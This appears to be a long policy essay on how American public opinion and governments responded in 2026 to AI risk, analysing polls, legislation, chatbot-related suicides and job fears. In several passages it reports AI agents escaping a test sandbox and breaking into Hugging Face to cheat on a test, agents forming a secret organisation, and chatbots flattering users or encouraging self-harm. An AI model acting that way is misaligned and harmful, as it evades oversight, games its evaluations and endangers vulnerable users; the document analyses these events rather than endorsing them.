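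Concern was lower two years later, at 37% in March 2025, and then rose to 43% in June (YouGov, 2025). That six-point rise is barely larger than sampling error would explain, assuming both surveys had the four-point margin that YouGov gives for June. The share expecting AI to have negative effects on society rose more clearly, from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Opinion was therefore already turning against AI a year before the break-in, and any rise in 2026 might be a continuation of that trend.

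The last good measure of public opinion before the break-in is a survey of 3,008 registered voters conducted between 29 May and 3 June 2026. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, while 6% put AI among their top two issues.

Surprisingly, voters who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were barely more likely than others to rank it as a top issue. The Argument reports that 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but didn't rank AI as a top issue. Another 2% or so did both, which is roughly one in 14 of the 27% who expected extinction. Among the remaining 73% of voters, about one in 18 ranked AI as a top issue, or 4% of all voters. These fractions are approximate because the poll figures are rounded.

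The magazine's explanation was that the danger stays theoretical until people see it in their lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Its data director, Lakshya Jain, compared AI with abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but they didn't show how badly it would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it.

### Opinion after the two events

On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, including 38% who were very concerned. The 73% looks like a large increase from YouGov's 43% in June 2025.

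Much of the gap could come from the wording. YouGov asked about AI *causing* the end of the human race, while Quinnipiac asked whether future systems could *potentially threaten* human survival, which is easier to agree with. YouGov's experiment suggests that question order matters little, but it didn't test a softer version of the claim. Concern has probably risen since 2025, given the earlier trend, but the difference between the two pollsters' figures can't show by how much.

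Quinnipiac University Poll repeated one question from its March 2026 survey in September. This time, 53% expected AI to make their own daily lives worse on balance, while 34% expected it to make them better. The pollster calls this "little changed" from March, although the break-in and the resignation happened between the two surveys.

This is weaker evidence of indifference than it seems, because the question is about daily life. A nurse who read about the break-in and concluded that AI might one day escape control would have no reason to change her answer about what AI does for her now.

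When asked which worried them more, 52% of respondents chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Both of the year's big stories were about AI acting on its own, but that had not become the main fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found in mid-September that most Americans do worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people. The results are compatible, since someone can worry about both dangers and still fear human misuse more.

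#### Is a three-point rise real?

Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reported that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. Ipsos surveyed 1,277 adults over the four days ending 20 September. The rise equalled the 3-point margin of error, so it might seem borderline statistically significant.

A margin of 3 points applies to a single poll, however, and a comparison of two polls contains the error of both. The standard error of the difference, which is its typical chance variation, is

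√(0.39 × 0.61/1,277 + 0.36 × 0.64/1,277) ≈ 0.019, or 1.9 points.

This assumes the August poll was the same size, because Reuters doesn't give its sample size. A 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3.8 points, which is larger than the observed rise. If opinion had not changed, two such polls would differ by three points or more about 12% of the time.

The "new high" in the headline may be sampling noise. The polls are consistent with anything from a fall of about one point to a rise of nearly seven that month, but not with a dramatic swing. Ipsos would have needed about 2,000 people in each poll for a three-point rise to be statistically significant.

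Lack of news doesn't seem to explain why opinion moved so little. In the September poll, 69% said they had followed reports of major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

#### The open question

Those polls all measure prompted concern or general attitudes. Gallup also asks Americans every month to name the country's most important problem, without prompting them with a list. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, the category for advances in computers and technology stayed at or below 1% from April to September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

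Gallup lets people name more than one problem, and the answers add up to more than 130%. Respondents could have named AI as a second or third worry, but almost none did.

The score rose slightly, from below 0.5% in May, June and July to 1% in August and September. The timing fits an effect of the break-in, since Gallup (2026) did its July interviews between the 1st and the 19th, nearly all of them before OpenAI admitted responsibility. But the score was also 1% in April, three months before the break-in, and Gallup's samples are small. Gallup (2026) interviewed 1,001 adults in April. In a sample of that size, "below 0.5%" means at most five people and "1%" means roughly five to 15, so the increase could amount to one extra person.

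Some people worried about AI taking their jobs may have answered "unemployment", which Gallup counts separately. But that category was only 1% in September, so it doesn't include many of them.

The Argument's 6% is higher than Gallup's 1% or less, perhaps partly because The Argument asked registered voters for their top two issues, while Gallup asked all adults about the country's problems.

Governments can act on an issue even when it scores this low. The environment, pollution and climate change together also scored 1% in each of those months, and many governments have climate laws and agencies to enforce them. The US Senate ratified the Kigali agreement on refrigerant gases although almost nobody was demanding it. But a low score suggests that few voters will punish a politician for letting an AI bill fail, so the bill's supporters need another source of pressure, such as organised experts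 or companies that want common rules.

The November midterm elections fit this pattern. PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters' top issues* (2026) reports an Associated Press poll in which about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue and about three in ten the state of democracy. A week later, a headline in the Center for AI Safety's newsletter read "US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation", but those candidates may have won for other reasons.

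### What the timing of the polls cannot show

The break-in, the later disclosures, the resignation and a summer of protest against data centres all happened between Quinnipiac's March and September surveys. If the numbers had jumped, nobody could have told how much of the jump each event caused.

The two Reuters/Ipsos polls were taken closer together. The August one came after the break-in and before the resignation, so comparing them can help show the effect of September's events but not July's. But on the Sunday before Coxon's post, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki urged the industry to slow down. On the day of the post, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model had solved one of the hardest open problems in mathematics, about the equations for the motion of fluids. A respondent who became more worried that month could have been reacting to any of these events.

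Stable totals can also hide changes in individual opinions. If 5% of people became more hostile to AI because of the break-in and another 5% became friendlier because a chatbot had helped them, the total would stay the same. To detect this, a survey has to return to the same people instead of drawing a new sample each time.

The polls may also have been taken too early. People may need to hear about several incidents before they change their minds, or may not decide how much AI matters to them until a candidate campaigns on it. It is just as likely that an early change in opinion would fade, as Ungar found that interest in climate change did soon after the 1988 drought. A poll taken three weeks after the resignation can't show whether a change will last.

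### The break-in and the eight criteria

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) calls the break-in a "warning shot", a term the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation had already used for it in the summer. The break-in clearly wasn't a warning shot under the definition that requires a global catastrophe, but it comes much closer to meeting the eight criteria for an event that could bring about a halt.

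The incident could be traced to its cause far more clearly than the ozone hole could in 1985. OpenAI named its own models within days, and outside investigators could read over a thousand records of what individual agents had done and why. A pandemic, by contrast, might never be traceable to an AI model.

The event did happen, and it was timely, since the damage appears to have been limited and no catastrophe had occurred. It is unclear how much time it left for a response. The Center for AI Safety thinks it will take years to build computer security strong enough to contain such models, while the models are improving much faster.

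The HuggingFace incident was only partly unexpected. Researchers had long seen models cheat on tests, and people in AI safety had predicted escapes for decades. But the idea of agents building a secret organisation of their own was new to most people, and it gave journalists a better story. *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (Axios, 2026) uses the heading "They sacrificed their own" for behaviour that Wijk and colleagues describe more drily, as agents running experiments that risked failing their own tasks.

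However, the break-in was not very visceral. Nobody died, no petrol stations ran out of fuel, and most people had probably never heard of Hugging Face. To follow the story, readers also had to understand what a sandbox was and why a model would attack one company to cheat on another company's test.

The incident also wasn't sudden from the public's point of view. Hugging Face announced an attack on 16 July, OpenAI took responsibility days later, more details emerged in early August, and the full investigation appeared on 26 August. The incident doesn't fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, because the company knew about it before the public did and controlled much of what came out, although it was unusually open.

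It is harder to tell whether the break-in caused a backlash against AI development. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% of Americans said slowing AI development would be good and 13% said it would be bad, but there is no earlier reading to show whether the break-in changed opinion. Another possible response to the incident is to build better sandboxes, which wouldn't slow development. Axios reports that researchers don't expect stronger security alone to prevent a repeat.

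Members of Congress had bills ready within weeks, but supporters of a slowdown were less prepared. More than a thousand employees of frontier companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help develop the tools for a slowdown. An agreed slowdown would need a way to check that every company and country was keeping to it, and the signatories in effect conceded that nobody had one yet.

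Overall, the break-in meets the criteria about evidence but falls short on those about emotion. People who already followed AI learned a lot from it, but it had little emotional effect on everyone else.

### Why one person's testimony may have travelled further

Coxon's post contained no new evidence of danger. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more senior people had said much the same. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks. Jan Leike's post about leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's post about leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million in two days. Coxon's post drew about 19 times as many views as Leike's.

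These counts are poor measures of opinion. Lichtenberg at one point treats them as "over 100 million accounts", but one account can view a post many times, and someone who views a post may disagree with it or scroll past. Nobody has an equivalent number for the break-in, so the claim that the testimony spread further than the incident, though plausible, rests on an impression of the news coverage and on how politicians reacted.

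Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, said he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty. According to Lichtenberg, none of the earlier warnings had produced such an immediate response from both sides of politics.

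Part of the explanation may be that the post named the harm. To get from the break-in to a catastrophe, a reader has to imagine more capable agents, a worse target and nobody able to stop them. Coxon described a catastrophe in one sentence, with the readers and their families as the victims. On the six tests for a signal, his testimony does well on personal threat, where almost every technical signal of AI risk does badly, but it scores nothing on measurement.

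Coxon also told Axios that he left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested, so he no longer gained from raising the company's value. Economists call this a costly signal, an action that would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that critics accuse Anthropic and OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to push up their valuations and attract regulation that would favour them. Axios disagrees, because dozens of people inside the companies have sounded increasingly frightened to its reporters, and they see models that outsiders don't. Coxon's lost equity is good evidence that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that he was right.

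Sincerity can't be the full explanation, since Hinton and Leike also gave up important jobs. Public agreement from people who still worked at Anthropic was more unusual. Besides Hubinger, Samuel Marks endorsed the account, and Joe Benton called it "broadly accurate". These employees took some risk, because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and would have to disclose their risks to investors (Fortune, 2026). Unlike the students in the smoke-filled room, who saw only calm faces, people outside the industry saw experts in September who did not look calm, which may have persuaded some of them more than a technical report could.

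The timing also helped. Lichtenberg thinks growing anger about data centres had made Americans more willing to listen by September than when Sharma resigned. The break-in must have helped too, because a warning about uncontrollable AI sounds less like science fiction eight weeks after AI agents have hacked a company. Comparing the effect of the testimony with that of the incident is therefore not a fair test, because the incident prepared the audience for the testimony.

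Lichtenberg also takes seriously the less flattering explanation of luck. The economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often. A cascade can start because a few large accounts happen to share a post at the right moment, and it can spread true and false claims equally well. If that is what happened, campaigners would be wrong to look for a formula in Coxon's wording, and the next resignation might reach a million people again.

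### What governments and companies did

The table lists the main responses and how firmly the record ties each of them to the break-in or the resignation.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Link to the two events |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | OpenAI brings in investigators from METR and Redwood Research | Direct result of the break-in |
| By 4 August | Anthropic searches its past tests for escapes | Direct result of the break-in |
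| 28 July | Employees publish "Pacing the Frontier" | Uncertain; the idea is older |
| By 4 August | Members of Congress introduce the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act | Plausible for the break-in |
| 9–10 September | American and British politicians call for a pause, a ban or a treaty | Direct reaction to the resignation |
| By 29 September | The United States and China begin a dialogue on AI | Not a result of the resignation |
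| 29 September | Six companies sign a White House accord | Plausible for both, unproven |
| November | Plaintiffs sue AI companies over loss of control | Direct for California's suit |

Of the responses listed, the companies' own investigations have the clearest cause. They also require the least effort, and none of them limits what a company may build.

The two bills are more ambitious. The Frontier Act would let the government suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow down or fully shut down their systems. Both address models that are dangerous while still inside the company, before any customer uses them. The July agents were at that stage, so a link to the break-in is plausible, but drafting a bill takes time and the sponsors may have begun earlier.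 Both bills have only been introduced and are still very far from passing.

Several other responses can be traced to before July. Anthropic had proposed a collective slowdown by mid-June, so the employees' letter took up an existing idea. The letter was mainly about AI automating AI research, and the escape of some agents from a test was at most a supporting example. By 4 August, five weeks before Coxon resigned, there were reports that the United States and China planned to hold talks in September. The US government had also restricted Anthropic's new model, Fable, in June and lifted the restrictions by early July, so it was evidently willing to intervene before the agents escaped or Coxon resigned.

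The White House accord is the most prominent response and the hardest to trace. On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the major AI companies, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) calls a set of voluntary commitments. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The "Super Intelligence" in its title is Trump's preferred name for AI.

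The accord came three weeks after the resignation, and better internal controls are an obvious request after agents have escaped from a test. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended, which suggests that the companies had public opinion in mind. Still, Trump might have held the meeting anyway.

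The accord is disappointing for people who hoped for another Montreal Protocol, which set binding cuts. A company that breaks the accord risks little more than embarrassment, and Duball concludes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation. Open Magazine reports that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, and independent audits would at least provide evidence to base such rules on.

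The courts may produce a firmer response. On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026). No other response is so explicitly tied to the attack, and the lawsuit doesn't depend on how many Americans mention AI in Gallup's polls.

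## Chatbots as the public's direct experience of AI

About half of American adults now use AI chatbots, so they can form a view of AI without reading about escaped agents or resignations. If people learned from ordinary use how dangerous AI might become, campaigners would have much less persuading to do.

### Concern jumped before most people had tried a chatbot

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, has asked Americans how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that 38% felt more concerned than excited in 2022. The figure rose to 52% in 2023, was 50–51% for the next two years and returned to 52% in June 2026.

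OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, about two weeks before Pew took its 2022 reading. Trying ChatGPT probably doesn't explain all of the 14-point rise in the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI. Only 18% of adults had used it in 2023, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). If those users had been as concerned as everyone else in 2022, and all the rest of them had then become more concerned than excited, that would explain only about 11 of the 14 points.

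The age groups show the same pattern. The first three columns give the percentage who were more concerned than excited, and the last gives the percentage who use chatbots.

| Age | Concerned, 2022 | Concerned, 2023 | Concerned, 2026 | Use chatbots, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 29 | 42 | 55 | 66 |
| 30–49 | 34 | 48 | 51 | 61 |
| 50–64 | 43 | 59 | 47 | 42 |
| 65 and over | 45 | 61 | 59 | 23 |

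Concern rose by 16 points in 2023 among people over 65, who use chatbots least, and by 13 points among those under 30. News coverage is a more likely cause than chatbot use, because it could reach people who had never opened ChatGPT. In spring 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the risks, and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement that compared the risks of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war.

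The plateau in concern after 2023 is harder to interpret. Chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, while concern barely changed. (The true growth in use could be larger, because Pew changed its wording from "have you ever used" to "ever use", and someone who tried a chatbot once and gave up might count in the first figure but not the second.) Between 2023 and 2026, concern rose 13 points among under-30s and fell 12 points among people aged 50 to 64. The flat total hides these changes, so it is weaker evidence that using a chatbot doesn't affect how people feel about AI.

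Pew's question also misses some changes in opinion, because someone who was already more concerned than excited and then became terrified would give the same answer as before. The question is about AI in daily life, which covers spam and homework as well as catastrophe. Pew Research Center (2026) finished the latest survey on 28 June, before the public knew of the break-in at Hugging Face.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% by 2025, then rose to 39%.

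### Alarm or familiarity

People who expect chatbot use to raise concern about AI think many of us underestimate the technology until we see it do something we thought only a person could do. Holly Elmore, for example, started campaigning for a pause in AI development after seeing ChatGPT hold a conversation.

The opposite view is that using AI makes it seem ordinary. A chatbot that drafts emails soon seems about as threatening as a spellchecker. Its mistakes can also make it look ridiculous, which makes it hard to fear that AI will take over the world. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries advised people to put glue on pizza, and users shared screenshots of chatbots miscounting the r's in "strawberry".

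AI abilities are very uneven. A model can fail at something a child finds easy and still complete a software task that would take a professional all day. People who see only the failure may naturally but wrongly infer that the model can't do harder tasks either.

Gallup's results suggest that the public has noticed AI's progress, though slowly. Between 2023 and 2026, the share of Americans who think AI is worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their answer now think AI is about as good as a person, and Americans still rate it below people on every task that Gallup asked about in both years. In the last 20 months of that period, the time horizons that METR measured for the best public models grew from about an hour to about a day.

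Part of the reason may be what people use chatbots for. Gottfried and colleagues found that 42% of adults use them to search for information and 25% for fun, while 38% of employed adults use them at work. Someone who asks for a recipe learns nothing about whether the same model could spend a day breaking into a company's computers. They are also using the model in the setting where its developer has worked hardest to make it polite, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test and had no user to please.

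People also seem to separate their own experience of chatbots from their view of AI in general. In the same survey, 30% of adults (about six in ten users) said chatbots helped their productivity, and 5% (about one in ten users) said they hurt it. Yet 40% expected AI to be bad for society over the next 20 years, and only 16% expected it to be good.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

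Surveys often find that people who use AI fear it less. In a British poll, 56% of people who had never used AI saw it as a risk, compared with 26% of weekly users, according to the Tony Blair Institute's *Almost twice as many Britons see AI as a risk* (2025).

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found a similar pattern among 1,330 Americans surveyed in May 2024. They asked about eight worries, from misleading photos and audio clips in elections to conscious robots. After they allowed for gender, education, trust in science and several other differences, people who had used a tool like ChatGPT scored about a quarter of a point lower than non-users on a seven-point scale of concern, about the same as the gap between men and women. The gap between users and non-users in support for developing AI further was bigger, at nearly a full point.

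The gap in concern between users and non-users could appear even if using AI had no effect on people's views, because worried people may be less likely to start using it. Suppose that half of a group of 1,000 people are worried about AI before chatbots exist. If 30% of the worried people and 70% of the others then start using chatbots, and nobody changes their mind, 150 of the 500 users and 350 of the 500 non-users will be worried. A pollster would find 30% concern among users and 70% among non-users, a wider gap than the British one.

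Using chatbots could even be making people more worried in this example. If one in ten unworried users became worried, the share of worried users would rise from 30% to 37%, still far below the share among non-users.

This kind of selection does happen, since many people evidently avoid chatbots because they already distrust AI. In *Why don’t people use chatbots?*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked non-users for their reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, worry about personal information for 54% and distrust of the answers for 45%. Statistical controls like those of Palm and colleagues adjust only for differences that researchers measured.

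Young adults also break the pattern. They use chatbots more than any other age group, yet their concern has risen by 16 points since 2024. Any reassurance from familiarity hasn't been enough to offset their other reasons for worry, such as fear for their jobs.

#### An experiment

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by deciding at random who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia did this in July 2023 with 1,041 working-age people in Britain (*Rage Against the Machine?*, 2024). Everyone did three typical office tasks: improving an email about a workplace dispute, judging which of two opposing texts was more persuasive, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to.

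Those who used ChatGPT became more positive about AI. They were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. They were no more afraid of losing their jobs, but they became more supportive of government help with retraining. The researchers had chosen the tasks to show off ChatGPT's abilities, so if surprise at those abilities normally frightened people, the experiment should have detected it.

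This study is the best evidence for the familiarity account, but it covers a narrow case. Participants spent only half an hour on office tasks, and the researchers questioned them immediately afterwards. All of them already had ChatGPT accounts, so anyone likely to be shocked by it may already have got over the shock, though 23% said they never used it. The model was also much weaker than today's. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government* adds that people may see more risk to their own jobs as companies adopt more powerful AI.

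There are signs of that among American workers. Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, reports that people who use AI at least several times a week are more than twice as likely as occasional users to fear their job will disappear within five years. Selection could explain this result too, but in the other direction, because people whose jobs AI can do are likely to use it more. Workers can also fear for their jobs while thinking that talk of human extinction is silly.

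The evidence doesn't settle which account is right. The experiment supports the familiarity account, at least in the short run, but the rising concern among young adults shows that years of use don't reliably make people less worried. There is very little evidence that ordinary use teaches people about catastrophic risk specifically, and not much reason to expect it to.

### Deaths and delusions

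For some families, a chatbot is a serious danger. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with an invented companion on the chatbot service Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google that October. In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle her case and several others.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

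More lawsuits followed in 2026. In June, a Canadian mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's suicide. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes the case as the latest to accuse the company of failing to deal with dangerous conversations. In October, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, filed three suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

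Not all the cases involve suicide. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* covers parents who blame their daughter's death on ChatGPT's advice about reducing medication. Gottfried and colleagues found that one in five American adults uses chatbots for medical advice.

Other users have lost touch with reality. A California man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT drew him deeper into his delusions when he described them, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user is particularly risky for someone in that state, because it may affirm delusions that a friend or relative would probably challenge.

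These are allegations, and a complaint gives only one side. Suicide usually has several causes, so even a full record of the conversations may not show what would have happened without the chatbot. Cause and effect are also unclear in the wider research. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. Greater use of social chatbots predicted greater loneliness on one measure. On a broader and more stable measure, the clearer result was that people who felt less connected later used chatbots more.

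Many chatbot users are vulnerable. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. Many of them would have been at risk anyway, and some may have got help from the chatbot. But if it responded badly to 1% of them, a failure rate that might look good in a safety test, that would affect 12,000 people a week.

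### The laws that followed

American states have responded to these harms with binding laws. California passed its first law on companion chatbots in October 2025 and went further in September 2026. The new laws limit chatbot sessions, as Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. They also require developers to publish yearly assessments of the risks to children and submit their products to independent audits. Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026) shows Adam Raine's mother with his photograph at an event for the laws.

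New York followed on 28 October. Its law bans companies from offering under-18s chatbots that pretend to be human, build emotional dependency, encourage self-harm or hold sexually explicit conversations. Xinhua's *New York signs law to protect children from AI chatbots* (2026) reports a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 and says the state will set up a website for complaints. In June, PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026) described the states as filling a gap that Congress had left.

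The Hugging Face break-in drew a weaker response. The bills in Congress that might address such incidents have only been introduced, and the White House accord is voluntary. The chatbot cases had advantages that the break-in lacked. Parents can easily imagine their own child in the same position. The conversations often survive on the user's phone or account, so it is clear which product was involved. Legislators could also write rules for children's chatbots without asking anyone to stop building more powerful models.

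The laws leave a large gap even when judged by their own aims. New York's restrictions apply only to minors, so they would not have helped the California man with bipolar disorder.

### Do these harms say anything about catastrophe?

A chatbot that encourages self-harm is arguably a visible sign of catastrophic AI risk. OpenAI didn't want ChatGPT to do this and had trained it not to. If it did so anyway, the company had failed to control its own model, and loss of control is one of the main routes to catastrophe.

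The argument is stronger when it identifies a shared cause. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback from users. That feedback was a proxy for helpfulness, and training on it taught the model to please people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were also optimizing for a proxy, in their case a passing score. In August 2025 OpenAI also admitted that ChatGPT's safety training could become less reliable during long conversations, which is worrying for anyone who plans to let agents work unsupervised for days.

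The reply is that the two dangers have different causes and need different remedies. A chatbot can harm a vulnerable person without having its own goals or being especially capable. Some of the harm may also come from companies' choices. A service that gives its characters human personalities and encourages long conversations may be working much as its designers intended. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that the June lawsuit blames the chatbot's design. If that is right, the company's fault was closer to selling a car without seat belts than to losing control of an experiment.

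The remedies hardly overlap either. Age checks, session limits and referrals to crisis lines could save lives, but none would have stopped the July break-in, which began inside a company's own tests. California's independent audits might be more useful, since they could create a profession of outside inspectors and get companies used to letting them in. But an auditor who can check a chatbot for risks to children won't necessarily know how to check whether an agent can escape.

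On balance, the chatbot cases are weak evidence about the risk of catastrophe. They are evidence against the view that developers can simply train a model to behave well and rely on it to do so everywhere, but they don't show whether a far more capable model would seek power or whether people could stop it.

Auditors could gather better evidence by trying the same set of difficult conversations on every new model and publishing how often each model responds dangerously. If the failures continued after years of serious effort to fix them, that would support the idea that developers can't fully control their models. If they quickly became very rare, carelessness would look like the better explanation for the early deaths. As with the blackmail scenes, the test would lose much of its value if the auditors published every conversation.

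## Job loss and data centres as threats felt at home

Most people will never suffer serious harm from a chatbot, but many can imagine losing a job to AI or living near a data centre, a huge building full of computers that companies use to train and run AI models. Someone with either worry might want stricter rules for AI companies even if they have never thought about AI causing a catastrophe.

### What people expect AI to do to jobs

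In June 2026, 71% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024, according to McClain and Park. The increase was largest among people under 30, from 61% to 73%. They used to be less likely than people aged 30 to 64 to expect job losses, but are now about as likely.

People under 30 are often looking for a first job, so a drop in hiring affects them first. *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors since 2022* (Gioino, 2026) reports that graduates in subjects exposed to AI are settling for lower-paid work in shops and restaurants.

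Workers are much less worried about their own jobs. The Quinnipiac University Poll has asked about both, and Quinnipiac University (2026) lists the earlier results:

| | May 2023 | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults who expect AI to reduce job opportunities | – | 56% | 70% |
| Workers concerned that AI may make their own job obsolete | 24% | 21% | 30% |

Worry about one's own job is lower, but it grew proportionally faster between 2025 and 2026, by about two-fifths compared with a quarter. Still, only 10% of workers were very concerned.

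Other pollsters found a smaller rise or none. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 63% of Americans expected fewer jobs, about the same as in September 2025. The two results are compatible if most of the change came in the middle of 2025. YouGov also asks working Americans twice a year how worried they are that their own work could be automated in their lifetime. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) notes that most surveys capture opinion only once.

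In June 2026, about half of Americans feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work, according to The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026). The figure was 61% for Democrats and 47% for Republicans. Many households have more than one worker, so the share of people who fear for a job in their household should be higher than the share who fear for their own.

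### Why people fear more for the country than for themselves

There is a similar gap in Britain. In a YouGov survey for the training company Udemy, 70% of British respondents were concerned about AI's impact on the economy and 39% about its effect on themselves, according to Digital Watch's *Most workers see AI risk but not for themselves*. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, thinks people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

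That may be true, but the two answers don't contradict each other. If AI eliminated one job in ten, people who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the nine in ten workers who expected to keep theirs. *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a similar forecast from the bank Goldman Sachs. A worker who accepted that forecast and knew nothing else would put their own risk at about 9%. By that standard, 30% of workers being concerned looks like a lot of worry rather than complacency.

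The questions also cover different periods. Pew asks about the next 20 years, and many of today's workers will have retired by the end of that period. People also know their own jobs in detail, including the parts that AI can't do yet, but they know only the outline of other people's. An accountant, for example, might think a teacher mostly explains things that a chatbot could explain.

### What the labour figures show

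So far, official figures don't show mass unemployment. Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that the US unemployment rate fell to 4% in November. But employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, when they had been expected to add 90,000.

*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman's economists counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while employers nationwide normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Using its own model, Goldman estimated that as of June AI was reducing employment in the affected industries by a net total of about 11,000 jobs a month.

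The monthly count of AI layoffs is too erratic to be a good indicator. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts the job cuts that employers announce, by the reason they give. Employers cited AI for 38,579 cuts in May, a record, and for only 1,265 in October. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives 20,992 for November, more than 16 times the October figure. These swings are far larger than any change in AI's ability to do people's jobs over those months.

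A few large announcements can move the count, and some describe plans that will take years. Procter & Gamble, for example, intends to cut 20% to 30% of its supply-chain staff by 2030 through automation. The total number of announced cuts, for all reasons, also fluctuates. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) puts November's total at 75,321, up 71% from October, but *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026) reports that cuts in the first 11 months of the year were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025.

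Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that in November consumer-goods makers and insurers joined technology companies in citing AI. This change may matter more than the total.

#### The missing white-collar jobs

Counting layoffs may miss people who were never hired. Researchers at the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two groups that study work, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if their growth had followed its 2005 to 2019 trend. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) quotes the researchers' explanation that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

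The fall of 700,000 is a count, while the 1.5 million is an estimate based on the old trend continuing. That trend would have produced 33.4 million of these jobs, and there are about 31.9 million. If the trend had been half a percentage point a year slower from 2019 onwards, the estimate would fall by about 1.1 million. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap.

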